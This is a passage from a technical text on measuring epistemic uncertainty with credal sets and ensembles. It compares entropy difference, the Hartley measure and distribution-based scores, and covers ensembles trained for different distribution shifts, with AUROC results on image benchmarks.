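A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that the modeller considers plausible. The credal wrapper builds one from the range of the ensemble members' probabilities and scores it by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set.

This makes the score depend on the most extreme members. If four members give a class a probability of 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.5, the mutual information is 0.10 bits and the entropy difference is 0.53 bits. If 99 members predicted 0.9 and one predicted 0.5, the mutual information would fall to 0.007 bits, but the entropy difference would stay the same. A credal set therefore keeps a single member's disagreement visible when averaging would hide it. Errors that all members share still go undetected, because they cancel out of the distance between the highest and lowest predictions,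 just as they do out of the spread.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared credal sets with ordinary distributions over predictions, building both from the same members' outputs. They used six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, with ten runs of each. The table gives average AUROCs for five of their six measures. The first two columns of results are from models trained on CIFAR-10, and the last is from models trained on photographs of ships.

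| Measure | Built from | House numbers | Clothing | Corrupted ship images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.825 |
| Variance of the probabilities | distribution | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.830 |
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.851 |
| Entropy difference | credal set | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.793 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | credal set | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.856 |

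The Wasserstein distance here measures the absolute differences between the members' predictions and the best single central distribution. The generalized Hartley measure adds up the probability left undecided by the set among each group of classes, with more weight on larger groups. With two classes, it is the difference between the highest and lowest probability.

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions. The entropy difference is flawed because it is 1 bit for a probability interval from 0 to 0.5 and also for one from 0 to 1, which is twice as wide. The Hartley measure avoids this, but calculating it involves every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes have far too many to list. The measures differed little when used to reject doubtful predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy under rejection was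 between 0.976 and 0.982 for all six.

### Members trained for different shifts

If the members of a credal ensemble differ only in their seeds, the ensemble captures only seed variance. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains each member for a different assumed shift between the training data and future data. In each batch, a member learns only from the fraction δ of examples with the highest loss. This approximates training for the worst case in which any example could become up to 1/δ times as common. With five members, δ is 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so the last member is trained normally.

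They trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well they detected CIFAR-100 images. The AUROCs separate the effect of the training from that of the credal set:

| Score | Ordinary members | Members trained for different shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Entropy difference of the credal set | 0.916 | 0.925 |

Each change added about 0.01. On house numbers, the two together raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.974. The method also did best on a medical task in which Wang, Faza and colleagues used the uncertainty to decide which predictions to reject. The test images of tissue came from other clinics and makes of scanner.

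It is less certain that disagreement between assumed shifts explains the gain. The results hardly changed when the lowest δ was 0.9, which meant that every member used at least nine tenths of each batch. The new training also made the individual members more accurate and raised the accuracy of their averaged prediction from 95.7 to 96.4 percent, so some of the gain may come from better networks. However, choosing examples by their loss worked better than choosing them at random. With 10 percent of the training labels wrong, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.871 with the highest-loss examples and 0.849 with random ones.

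Training for different shifts gives the members different biases, and those differences appear in the spread. The members are still trained on the same examples, so the spread leaves out most of the data variance. Nothing guarantees that the set contains the true distribution, and Wang, Faza and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The method also assumes that future data will resemble the hard examples in the training set. If a shortcut fits every training example, as the digit did in the images of digits above vehicles, there are no hard examples to expose it, and the members will presumably still agree.
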